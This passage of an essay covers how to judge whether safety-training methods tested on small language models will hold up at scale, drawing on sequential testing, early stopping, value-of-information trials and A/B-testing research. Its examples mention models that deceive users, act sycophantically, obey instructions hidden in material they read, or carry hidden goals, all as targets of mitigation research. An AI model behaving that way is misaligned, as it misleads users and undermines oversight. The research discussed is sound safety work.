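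Results on a small model can understate how much a technique would help on larger ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of safety training with the standard form on three sizes of one model family. On unfamiliar prompts, the staged form reduced harmful responses by 1.6 points more than the standard form at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points more at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. Its advantage grew because standard training worked much less well on the larger models, while the staged form performed about equally well at every size. The paper reports a single training run per size, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rise from 1.6 to 29 points is probably not all due to chance. A team that had tested the staged form only on the smallest model would have had little reason to continue.

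*Position* (2025) takes a much more confident view. It argues that leading AI companies should have to release small versions of their models, a proposal that depends on safety techniques transferring reliably from small models to large ones. It cites research on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Researchers learned vectors on models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for much larger ones. Across seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the translated vectors typically came within 5 to 10% of vectors made directly on the large models.

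That is good evidence that steering vectors carry over to larger models. The translation works because models of different sizes represent words in very similar ways, so a simple formula can convert one model's representations into another's. There is no such formula for a training method like the honesty team's, so the team has to train the larger model to find out whether the result holds.

The team could look for a trend by running the pilot on two sizes from one model family. With 200 conversations per model at each size, however, the difference between the two effects would have a standard error of about 5.3 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a method that keeps its full 6-point effect from one that loses all of it. With 2,000 conversations per model, the standard error would fall to about 1.7 points.

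### Two experiments with automated researchers

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether safety methods found on small models worked elsewhere. In both, AI agents did the research.

The April experiment, which cost about $18,000, concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

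Those scores came from one task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Anthropic reports that on the same small models, the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method, which relied on the strong model's own guesses, scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Those guesses were much poorer for code.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the full report describes it as one of the top performers, with a score of 0.78 on the small models.

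Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the strong model's preferences between pairs of replies, which the method uses to correct the weak teacher's labels. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct anything. The researchers suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, since they only had the model answer A or B without reasoning first.

This was one attempt with one method, and the model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so it can't show that size caused the failure. It does show that a method can succeed on small models because of a condition that happens to hold in them. Before scaling up, a team could list the conditions its method depends on and check whether the large model meets them, which costs far less than a training run.

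Wen and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, rejecting an idea because it fails on small models. In their experiment, approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough. These approaches might work on larger models, so a team that screens ideas only on small ones could miss them.

The August experiment had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure, but the researchers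 kept another benchmark hidden. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their results carried over to larger models. For each failure, they used one of the leading methods to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains on the hidden benchmark held up in all ten cases. At the larger size, treated models also did better than untreated ones in audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

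Ten successes out of ten is the most encouraging evidence so far for a team with a training method. But even the largest step up in model size was smaller than the sevenfold step in *DataDecide*. The researchers also transferred only one method per failure and compared it with no treatment, so they showed that the chosen methods still worked on larger models, but not whether they would still beat the alternatives. They also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

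A smaller analysis suggests that rank near the top of the agents' leaderboard meant little even when model size stayed the same. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different positions on the leaderboard for each of two failures, scoring them from 1 (safe) to 10. For deception, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the method near the bottom was clearly worse, but the middle method and the winner scored about the same. Chen and colleagues consider eight methods too few to settle the matter.

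The breadth of the pilot's tests mattered a great deal. When the agents could see only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. A larger trial with disguised harmful requests gave a similar result, with almost no average gain on unseen benchmarks. A method that doesn't carry over to another test of the same failure on the same model is a poor candidate for a larger model, and the team can check this without more training.

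The agents also worked on much larger models, including open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In the 60-hour run on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent could change only the training data, which kept each attempt quick and cheap. The winning method brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agents searched afresh on the large models, so these results are not evidence that methods transfer from small ones. But if agents can search that quickly on the target model, a team with access to it may not need a small substitute. Few teams outside the large developers have such access.

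### Social programmes that shrank at scale

Governments and charities have much longer experience of expanding programs that worked in small trials. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared the effects of nudges, such as reminders and simpler letters, in academic and government trials. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials run by two American government units, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points, about a sixth as much.

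DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the sixfold difference between the academic and government trials to selective publication, which small samples made worse. The median group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones, according to the 2020 working-paper version. Most of the remaining difference came from the nudges themselves, since the two sets of trials covered different topics and used different approaches. The difference therefore doesn't show that five-sixths of an effect vanishes at scale, and a safety team that has already shrunk its estimate for noise and selection should not divide it by six as well.

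No Lean Season, a programme in northern Bangladesh, is a clearer case of an effect that was lost when the programme was scaled up. It offered poor rural households a small loan so that one member could travel for work during the hungry months before the harvest. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that in experiments in 2008 and 2014, with about 7,000 households in total, the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant by 25 to 40 percentage points, from about 35%. Effects that large are hard to attribute to chance.

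The programme then grew almost tenfold in a year, from 16,268 households offered loans in 2016 to 158,155 in 2017. A large randomised trial of the 2017 round found no evidence that it increased migration. In *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, the charity evaluator GiveWell explains that it cut its forecast for the full programme from 80% to 40% of the migration effect in the most successful pilot group. GiveWell had called the 80% an educated guess, and had already lowered it from 100%, partly because an unpublished trial in 2013 had failed.

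Evidence Action, the charity behind the programme, closed it in 2019. *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons: the 2017 result and the loss of the charity's local partner after bribery allegations that an investigation could not corroborate. The charity did not conclude that such loans don't work.

Mitchell and colleagues think the main problem was how loan officers chose whom to approach. A loan makes a difference only to a household that couldn't otherwise afford the journey. But the lender judged its officers by how many loans they made, and the easiest people to lend to were those already planning to go. In 2018, only just over half of the households that should have received an offer remembered one, and those most likely to migrate anyway were the most likely to remember. The researchers also tested whether so many extra migrants had crowded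 each other out of jobs, and found no sign of it.

A safety technique could fail in the same way if the people who run production training have less time for it than the pilot team did, or if their managers judge them by different criteria. Even a precise pilot estimate would not account for this, because the pilot team applied the technique itself.

In 2018 the loans increased migration by about 12 points in the districts where the pilots had taken place. They had no effect in the neighbouring districts, although households there had similar incomes, education and histories of migration.

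## Testing in stages and stopping early

After a pilot, a team can usually run the follow-up study in stages and decide after each one whether to continue. Suppose experts have to read the honesty method's test conversations, at a cost of $200 a pair. The best size for a single follow-up is then about 700 conversations per model, with an expected net benefit of about $290,000. The team could instead start with 350 per model and add another 700 only if the updated expected effect is between 2 and 4 points, close to the break-even effect of 3. That raises the expected net benefit to about $320,000. The staged study uses slightly fewer conversations on average, about 670 per model, but more of them go to cases where the answer is still in doubt.

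Being able to stop early is more valuable when the later stages are the expensive ones, for example when the first stage uses existing models and the second needs a new training run. But using the data to decide whether to continue also changes what a significance test means.

### The cost of unplanned looks

Testing after each new batch of conversations and stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive more likely, because each test is another opportunity for the p-value to cross the threshold by chance. The team may be tempted to do this with another 50 conversations per model, since the pilot's p-value was 0.11. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often see this practice as a legitimate way to increase power.

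In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, the statistician Stuart Pocock (1978) calculated how quickly false positives build up. A team that tests a useless treatment at the 5% level has an 8% chance of a significant result if it looks twice, at equally spaced points. The chance is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. If the team never stops testing, it is certain to get a significant result eventually.

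Pocock also surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had looked at their results while the trial was running, but most of those who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### Planned looks

The remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one than a single test would require. Statisticians call this a group-sequential test, and they call each planned look an interim analysis. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. For an overall false-positive rate of 5%, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.0294 at either of two looks, or below 0.0158 at any of five. Course slides from the University of Washington (2023) give the two-look threshold as z = 2.18, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

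The O'Brien-Fleming version is much stricter early on. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives its limit on z as a constant divided by the square root of the amount of data so far. With two equally spaced looks, the first limit (2.80) is therefore √2 times the second (1.98).

Here is what both rules would require of the honesty method in a follow-up with 2,000 conversations per model and one look halfway:

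| Rule | Reduction needed at 1,000 (points) | Reduction needed at 2,000 (points) | Chance of stopping at 1,000 if true effect is 3 | Chance of stopping at 1,000 if true effect is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | no look | 2.3 | none | none |
| Pocock | 3.6 | 2.6 | 35% | 92% |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 4.7 | 2.3 | 16% | 78% |

Pocock's rule is more likely to stop the study early, but it makes the final test harder to pass. In one of Pocock's examples, a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value of about 0.04 would have been significant in a single test, but not with five looks. Pocock called the advantage interesting but inconclusive.

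The O'Brien-Fleming rule adds little to a study's maximum size. According to *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, a study with 500 participants per group that adds one interim look under this rule needs a maximum of between 502 and 519 per group to keep its power. The rule is usually the better choice for a team that mainly wants to avoid wasting money on an obvious result. If the looks can't be evenly spaced, the "alpha-spending" methods described in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* set the limits according to how much of the data has arrived.

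Adding interim analyses does not always make a trial more valuable. Flight, Julious and colleagues (2022), in *Expected value of sample information*, used pilot data to compare five designs for a trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke. The design with two O'Brien-Fleming analyses had the highest expected net benefit in all three scenarios. In one scenario, its expected net benefit was £5.5 million, compared with £5.2 million for a design with no interim analysis and £4.8 million for one with five Pocock analyses. The Pocock design also raised the maximum size from 292 participants to 352. The differences in net benefit were smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Stopping early saved little on average because at least 70% of the simulated trials ran to the final analysis under every design with an interim analysis.

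The savings are larger when the difference is clear enough for most studies to stop early. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to 1,000 pairs of models that process images and text. The test usually needed less than 40% of the benchmark when two models' scores differed by more than 2 points, but it typically needed all of it when they differed by less than 1.2 points. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, draws the same conclusion about sequential methods in general.

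All the limits in the table are for testing whether the honesty method has any effect. To test whether it is worth its cost, the team would have to add 3 points to each limit.

### Stopping after any conversation

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a look after every observation. It compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose the team knows from long experience that the untreated model deceives in exactly 20% of conversations, and wants to know whether the trained model's rate is still 20% or has fallen to 14%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real fall. The procedure is as follows:

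1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each deceptive conversation, multiply the score by 0.14/0.20, or 0.70. After each honest one, multiply it by 0.86/0.80, or 1.075.
3. If the score reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16, stop and conclude that the rate has fallen.
4. If the score drops to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, stop and conclude that it has not.
5. Otherwise, run another conversation.

The score is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the second hypothesis predicts the data than the first does. A fixed-size test would need about 250 conversations with the trained model to achieve the same error rates. Wald's test needs about 100 on average if the method is useless and about 155 if it works. But a single run has no maximum length and may last much longer than average.

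The pilot itself, with 28 deceptive and 172 honest conversations, would have ended with a score of 11.6, short of the upper boundary. (That is stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.11 suggests, because the calculation treats the 20% as known, whereas the pilot had to estimate it.)

Wald's boundaries assume that the team follows the rule, but e-values don't. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the technique does nothing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, explains it as a gambler's winnings from betting against the hypothesis that the technique does nothing. The odds are fair if that hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against that hypothesis.

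Wald's score already works this way. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 1.075, which equals 1. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. So once the score reaches 20, the team can conclude that the rate has fallen, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) stresses that this limit holds however often researchers look at the data and however they decide when to stop.

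A team that ended its pilot at 11.6 could therefore resume it months later from that score. Another 50 conversations with 7 deceptive ones, the same rate as before, would bring the score to about 21. If the team isn't sure of the 20% figure, it can run both models on the same scenarios and bet only on those where exactly one of them deceives. If the method does nothing, either model is equally likely to be the one that deceives.

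This freedom reduces statistical power somewhat. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) proves that e-values are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs that medical statisticians have used for decades, in which researchers may change a trial partway through. The two approaches differ in emphasis. Adaptive designs usually aim to use the whole 5% allowance for false positives, which makes them more sensitive, while e-values leave part of it unused so that the study can always continue. A team that can plan in advance when to check its results should use a group-sequential test. E-values suit AI agents that run experiments continuously, because nobody can predict how often the agents will check the results.

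### Dropping a useless technique after ten attempts

A few observations can be enough to reject a poor technique, which helps when each one is expensive. Suppose a team has a new method for discovering a hidden goal in a language model, and each test requires training a new model with such a goal. Existing methods succeed 10% of the time, and the new one would be worth pursuing if it succeeded 30% of the time.

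Cancer researchers face the same problem with new drugs, and many use a two-stage design that Richard Simon published in 1989. For 10% against 30%, with a false-positive rate of at most 5% and power of at least 80%, the design works like this:

1. Make 10 attempts. If at most 1 succeeds, drop the method.
2. Otherwise make 19 more, for a total of 29.
3. Continue with the method only if at least 6 of the 29 succeed.

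The chance of dropping a method with a 10% success rate at the first stage is the chance of 0 or 1 successes in 10:

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.349 + 0.387 ≈ 0.736

The test therefore drops a useless method after 10 attempts about 74% of the time and otherwise continues to 29, for an average of 15 attempts. The chance that a useless method passes both stages is 4.7%. A method that succeeds 30% of the time has a 15% chance of being dropped at the first stage and an 80.5% chance of passing both. These figures agree with those in *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis* (Mander and Thompson, 2010). A single-stage test with similar error rates takes 25 attempts, so Simon's design takes 10 fewer on average when the method is useless, but about 1 more when it works.

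Mander and Thompson object that Simon's design never stops early for success, so they let the study end at the first stage if the results are good enough. In one version, the team makes 13 attempts, drops the method if none succeeds, accepts it if at least 4 do, and otherwise continues to 24. A method with a 30% success rate then needs 17.5 attempts on average, compared with 26.2 under Simon's design, while a useless one needs 20.8 instead of 15. Simon's design therefore needs fewer attempts overall in a field where most new methods fail.

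### Stopping for futility

Simon's first stage is an example of stopping for futility, which means ending a study because it is unlikely to succeed. A more general method is to calculate the predictive probability of success. This is the chance that the finished study will meet its goal, given the data so far and the uncertainty about the true effect.

Suppose the honesty team is halfway through its follow-up. It will adopt the method if the final expected effect, which combines the prior, the pilot and the follow-up, is above 3 points. The first 1,000 new conversations per model show a reduction of only 1 point, which brings the expected effect down to 1.5. The remaining 1,000 would probably move that figure by less than a point, and the predictive probability that it ends above 3 is about 4%.

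The calculation will be badly wrong if the team assumes that the remaining conversations will show the pilot's 6-point effect. The team would then be ignoring what the first 1,000 conversations showed about the method, and the chance of success would seem to be about 65%.

Stopping for futility doesn't create false positives, but it lowers power, because some good methods start badly. The team therefore has to account for the stopping rule when it plans the size of the study.

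### Progression criteria fixed in advance

A study can also fail for reasons unrelated to the size of the effect. Progression criteria, fixed before the pilot starts, cover these reasons as well. They often have a green zone for proceeding, an amber zone for proceeding with changes and a red zone for stopping.

Alderson, Kaner and colleagues (2020), in *A pilot feasibility randomised controlled trial of two behaviour change interventions*, used such limits in a pilot with young people in care who drank or took drugs. For a green light, at least 80% of those offered one of two kinds of counselling had to receive it as planned, and at least 70% of all participants had to remain in the study after a year. The red limits were 20% and 50%. After a year, 54% remained, which was amber, but only 15 of the 76 offered counselling had attended any sessions, just under the red limit of 20%. The researchers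 had already added two sites and a £10 voucher to help with recruitment and could have argued for another change, but they concluded that a full trial in that form was not feasible.

The amber zone should be wide enough to allow for chance. Suppose the honesty team requires its grader to agree with human readers at least 90% of the time and checks 50 conversations. A grader whose true agreement rate is 90% would fail this test 38% of the time. If the team instead rejects the grader only below 80%, and treats 80% to 90% as an amber zone where it reads more conversations, the chance of wrongly rejecting that grader at this stage falls to about 1%.

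### Continuing only while the next stage is worth its cost

In a test of the effect itself, a fixed limit on the predictive probability can stop a study that is still worth running. Suppose the honesty team had found a reduction of 1.5 points halfway through instead of 1. The expected effect would then be 1.8 points and the predictive probability of success about 8%, so a rule that stops below 10% would end the study. But if removing a point of deception is worth $1 million, the second half is worth about $31,000 because it has a small chance of finding a worthwhile method. It would cost $20,000, at $20 a pair.

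Michael Dymock and colleagues build a whole trial on this comparison in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*. They call it a value-driven adaptive design. At every interim analysis, the researchers calculate the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) for the next stage:

ENBS = value gained while the stage runs + expected value of the best choice afterwards − value of the best choice now − cost of the stage

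The first term depends on which treatment people use in the meantime. If they are using the worse one, a longer study means a longer wait for the better one, and the ENBS falls. The procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate the net benefit as if the next stage would reveal the truth exactly. If even that is not positive, stop and make the best choice on present evidence.
2. Otherwise, calculate the ENBS for the real stage. If it is not positive, stop and choose.
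3. If it is positive, collect the data and start again.

In the honesty example, the ENBS at the halfway point is about +$11,000 if the reduction so far is 1.5 points and −$8,000 if it is 1 point, ignoring the cost of delay. The team should continue in the first case and stop in the second.

The rule can stop too soon because it values the next stage as if the team had to decide immediately afterwards. Suppose the team has seen the reduction of 1.5 points but buys conversations in batches of 100 instead of 1,000. A single batch would raise the expected effect to 3 points only if it showed a reduction of about 21 points, which is more than all the deception in the untreated model. The batch is therefore worth practically nothing and costs $2,000, so a team following the rule would stop, even though ten such batches together are worth $31,000 and cost $20,000.

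Dymock and colleagues deal with this by adding to the ENBS the average net benefit of the stage after next, counted as zero whenever that stage would not be worth running. This added term can't be negative, so looking one stage ahead gives a lower limit on the value of continuing, while perfect information gives an upper limit. The decision is unclear only when zero lies between these limits. A simpler precaution is to calculate the ENBS for several sizes of the next stage and continue if it is positive for any of them.

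Their case study is a simulated Australian trial of two ways to protect babies from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infection. Preventive treatment for the infant costs A$590, and vaccinating the mother costs A$330. At the price they put on avoiding a medical visit for RSV, vaccination is the better choice unless the share of infants who need a visit is at least 5 percentage points higher with it than with the infant treatment. The simulated trial could recruit up to 2,000 mothers and babies, in yearly groups of 500, and everyone outside the trial received the infant treatment until the trial ended.

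In the first scenario, 10% of infants needed medical care after the infant treatment and 18% after vaccination, so the infant treatment was better. In one simulated trial of this scenario, the ENBS was A$121 million at the start, A$101 million at the first analysis, A$6 million at the second and A$20,000 at the third, so the trial ran to the end. In the second scenario, the rates were 10% and 12%, so vaccination was the better choice. The ENBS was −A$77 million at the first analysis, and the trial stopped. Even perfect information would not have justified continuing, because the whole country would have had to wait longer for the cheaper option.

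In 10,000 simulated trials per scenario, the design led to the right choice 93.5% of the time in the first scenario and 97% in the second, with an average of 1,538 and 1,205 participants respectively. Looking two stages ahead gave the same decisions in the trials where the researchers tried it, but took about three days of computing instead of a few seconds. This supports using the faster method in trials with stages of 500 people, but doesn't show that it is safe for a team that checks its results after every few dozen conversations.

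The honesty team doesn't need to correct for repeated looks at the data, because it isn't claiming statistical significance. However, the design depends on a sound prior. If the prior allowed for much larger effects than such methods really have, frequent looks would give the team many chances to stop and adopt the method after a run of lucky results.

### Whether early stopping exaggerates the effect

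A study that stops early because the results look good has probably stopped at a lucky moment, so it is subject to the winner's curse. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises a review by Montori and colleagues, which found 143 medical trials that had stopped early for benefit, after recruiting an average of 63% of their planned participants. The median reported reduction in the risk of a bad outcome was 47%, and trials with fewer bad outcomes tended to report larger benefits.

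Few treatments work that well, but the review couldn't show how much of the benefit was luck, since effective treatments also lead to early stopping. The protocol *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* therefore proposed comparing trials stopped early with completed trials on the same question. Bassler and colleagues reported in 2010 that the trials stopped early showed larger effects on average.

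Suppose the honesty method's true effect in the invented follow-up is 3 points. Under Pocock's rule, the studies that stop halfway will report an average reduction of 4.8 points. Fewer studies stop halfway under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, but their average is 5.6 points because the limit for stopping is higher. The studies that continue to the end underestimate the effect. Under Pocock's rule they report about 2.5 points, because the studies with the luckiest results have already stopped. The average over all the studies is 3.3 points, so the exaggeration is slight for someone who reads them all but serious for someone who reads only those that stopped early.

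This is a good reason not to take the estimate from such a study literally, but not a reason to avoid stopping early. One remedy is to shrink the estimate toward the prior, which needs no extra correction for early stopping if the prior is right. Suppose the honesty team's follow-up stops halfway with a reduction of 4.8 points. Combining this result with the prior and the pilot gives an expected effect of 4.0 points, with a 24% chance that the true effect is below the break-even value of 3 points. Finishing the study would cost $20,000 and be worth about $58,000. Under Pocock's rule, the study would end there because the effect is clearly above zero, but the team could adopt the method immediately and still pay for the second half.

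People who distrust the prior can correct the estimate for the stopping rule instead. In the speech-therapy example, Flight and colleagues found that this correction lowered the estimated effect by 5% with two O'Brien-Fleming analyses and by 16% with five Pocock analyses. Or the team can run new conversations after stopping and report those separately, since the stopping rule didn't affect them.

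A study can also stop once its estimate is precise enough, whatever the result, which largely avoids favoring lucky results. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for tests of language models. In nine trial runs, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned tests while changing the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the measured rate is below 1%, the tool by default treats its estimate as five times less precise than it seems, because a short test can easily miss something rare.

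Rare failures are also a reason to be careful about stopping early for benefit, since a study that stops halfway has only half the evidence about side effects. If a new type of failure doesn't appear in 1,000 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, compared with 0.15% if it doesn't appear in 2,000.

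## Dividing a budget among many candidate techniques

A team that drops one technique early usually has others to test. Suppose the honesty team has dozens of untested training methods and a budget of $64,000, enough for 3,200 pairs of conversations at $20 a pair. It could spend the whole budget on one method, test 64 methods with 50 pairs each, or choose something in between.

### Many weak tests or a few strong ones

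The best split depends on what the team believes about methods it hasn't tested yet. As before, a method has to remove more than 3 points of deception to be worth using. We also assume that the team can adopt every method that passes and that their benefits are additive.

The table shows the expected total gain in points, after subtracting the cost of adoption, under two priors. Under the first, true effects follow the bell curve used so far, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. Under the second, one method in 50 is a breakthrough that removes 15 points, and the rest do nothing. If the team could learn every effect exactly, the average value of a method would be almost the same under both priors (0.25 and 0.24 points).

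| Methods tested | Conversations per model for each | Bell curve | Rare breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 400 | 0.76 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 200 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 100 | 0.37 | 4.4 |
| 64 | 50 | 0.08 | 3.9 |

Under the bell-curve prior, very small tests are nearly useless. A method tested on 50 conversations would have to show a reduction of about 22 points before its expected effect reached 3 points. Under the second prior, a method tested on 100 conversations needs to show a reduction of only about 12 points, and a breakthrough will reach that mark about 70% of the time.

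Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) prove in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* that when the prior is a bell curve, the value of a test follows an S shape as its size grows, unless the prior mean is exactly at the break-even point. The first few observations add almost nothing, then each one adds more than the last, then each adds less. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, a study of experiments at Netflix, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) use this shape to derive a rule for splitting a budget among similar ideas. The rule is to run as many tests as the budget allows at the size that gives the highest value per observation. In the example that size is about 325 conversations per model, so the team should test about ten methods. If it had fewer than 325 conversations in total, it should use them all on one method.

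The table leaves out the cost of building each method. If each one costs $50,000 to build, or 0.05 points at $1 million a point, the best number of methods to test falls from eight to four under the bell curve but stays at 32 under rare breakthroughs. Automated research agents lower this cost, which is a reason to test more methods.

A team might instead want to avoid overlooking any worthwhile method. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (Yang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) divides a fixed pool of subjects so that every test has the same chance of missing a real effect. If measurements are equally noisy, a method expected to remove 3 points gets four times as many conversations as one expected to remove 6. This is a sensible way to treat every method fairly, but it spends most of the budget on the methods expected to help least.

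### The tail of the distribution

Large internet companies run thousands of A/B tests a year, each a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best testing strategy depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare, very large successes. If most come from typical ideas (thin tails), a company should run a few large experiments. If most come from rare successes (very fat tails), it should try more ideas, possibly with smaller samples.

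Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, an early draft of the same paper, state the condition exactly. Suppose that the share of ideas with an effect larger than x is roughly proportional to 1/x^α when x is large. The exponent α measures how quickly large effects become rare. If α is 2, effects twice as large are a quarter as common. If α is 5, they are about 3% as common. The dividing line is α = 3:

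- If α is below 3, test every idea. If the budget is small, give them all the same sample.
- If α is above 3 and the budget is small, choose some of the ideas and ignore the rest.

Both parts assume that the average idea does slightly more harm than good, so that the default is to leave it out.

A rough argument explains why the line falls at 3. Imagine a company that adopts only ideas whose results are at least five standard errors above average. It will catch nearly every idea whose true effect is more than seven standard errors above average. The standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the noise in one observation and n is the sample size. Adding up all the effects beyond 7σ/√n gives

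value of a test ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

If α is 2, the value of a test grows with the square root of n. A test a quarter of the size is worth half as much, so four small tests are together worth twice as much as one large one. If α is 5, the value grows with n². A quarter-size test is worth a sixteenth as much, so four of them are together worth a quarter as much as the large one. If α is 3, the value is proportional to n, so splitting the sample doesn't change the total value.

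The best size for a test doesn't depend only on the tail, however. Sudijono and colleagues fitted bell curves to the effects in three Netflix programmes, which by the rule above should favour large tests. But if tests and adoption cost nothing, the best plan for a pool of 250 million users was to run several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix did. Even with a substantial fixed cost per test, the best number was several times Netflix's.

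In the honesty example, if adopting a method were free, even a small positive result would justify it. Under the bell curve, 64 tests of 50 conversations would then be worth about four times as much as eight tests of 400. A team should therefore ask how far the average technique is from being worth adopting before it debates the tails of the distribution.

### What Microsoft's experiments showed

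Azevedo and colleagues measured the tail using experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Their 2018 draft used the 1,466 experiments that remained after they removed unreliable data, with an average of about 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most changes barely affected it. The standard deviation of the measured effects was 0.063%, but the largest was 1.5%, or 24 standard deviations. The team said an improvement of 1% would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

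In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) put α at 1.31 for this measure, far below 3. By the draft's calculation, running 20% more experiments, each with a smaller sample, would raise the total gain by about 18%.

In the same draft, all four short-run measures of user experience had exponents below 1.4, but the two measures of long-run engagement, which engineers considered more important, had exponents near 4. The same programme could therefore need small tests on one measure and large tests on another, which matters for anyone who tests on a convenient proxy. Azevedo and colleagues also caution against applying their estimates to newer products or to unrelated fields such as anti-poverty programmes.

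Faulty experiments have to be removed because a few large errors can look like a fat tail. This problem matters more for a team that tests many techniques lightly and follows up the most extreme results. Suppose that one honesty pilot in 50 is a true breakthrough with a 15-point reduction, and another one in 50 has a broken grader that produces the same figure. A 15-point reduction is then as likely to come from the grader as from the method, so a team that gets an extraordinary result should first look for a mistake.

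### Fat tails make modest results less credible

A belief in rare breakthroughs justifies skepticism about most promising pilots. It implies a fat-tailed prior, which shrinks modest estimates severely and extreme ones only a little, because typical ideas do almost nothing and a modest result is probably luck. A bell-curve prior would shrink every estimate by the same proportion.

In a typical Bing experiment, an estimate 2.4 standard errors above zero, which most people would call significant, shrinks to about a fifth of its size, while one 3.6 standard errors above zero shrinks to about three-fifths. If the effects instead followed a bell curve with the same spread, both estimates would shrink to about two-fifths of their size.

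Azevedo and colleagues find that if a change costs nothing to implement, Bing should adopt it whenever the result is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. If implementation costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors, which is stricter than the usual significance test. If it costs five times that much, the threshold rises only to 3.61.

The pilot estimated that the honesty method gives a reduction of 6 points, or 1.6 standard errors. Under the rare-breakthrough prior, this result lowers the chance of a breakthrough from 2% to about 0.4%, because a method that removes 15 points would usually have shown a larger reduction. The expected effect is then only about 0.06 points, compared with 2.3 under the bell-curve prior. A team that believes in rare breakthroughs should therefore drop the honesty method and test something else. If the pilot had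 shown a reduction of 12 points, the chance of a breakthrough would be about 72%.

### Successive halving

The team doesn't have to fix every sample size in advance. It can test all the candidates lightly and then spend more on those that do well. Successive halving is a simple way to do this. Karnin, Koren and Somekh, in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, first proposed it, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) adapted it to choosing the settings of machine-learning systems. The procedure is:

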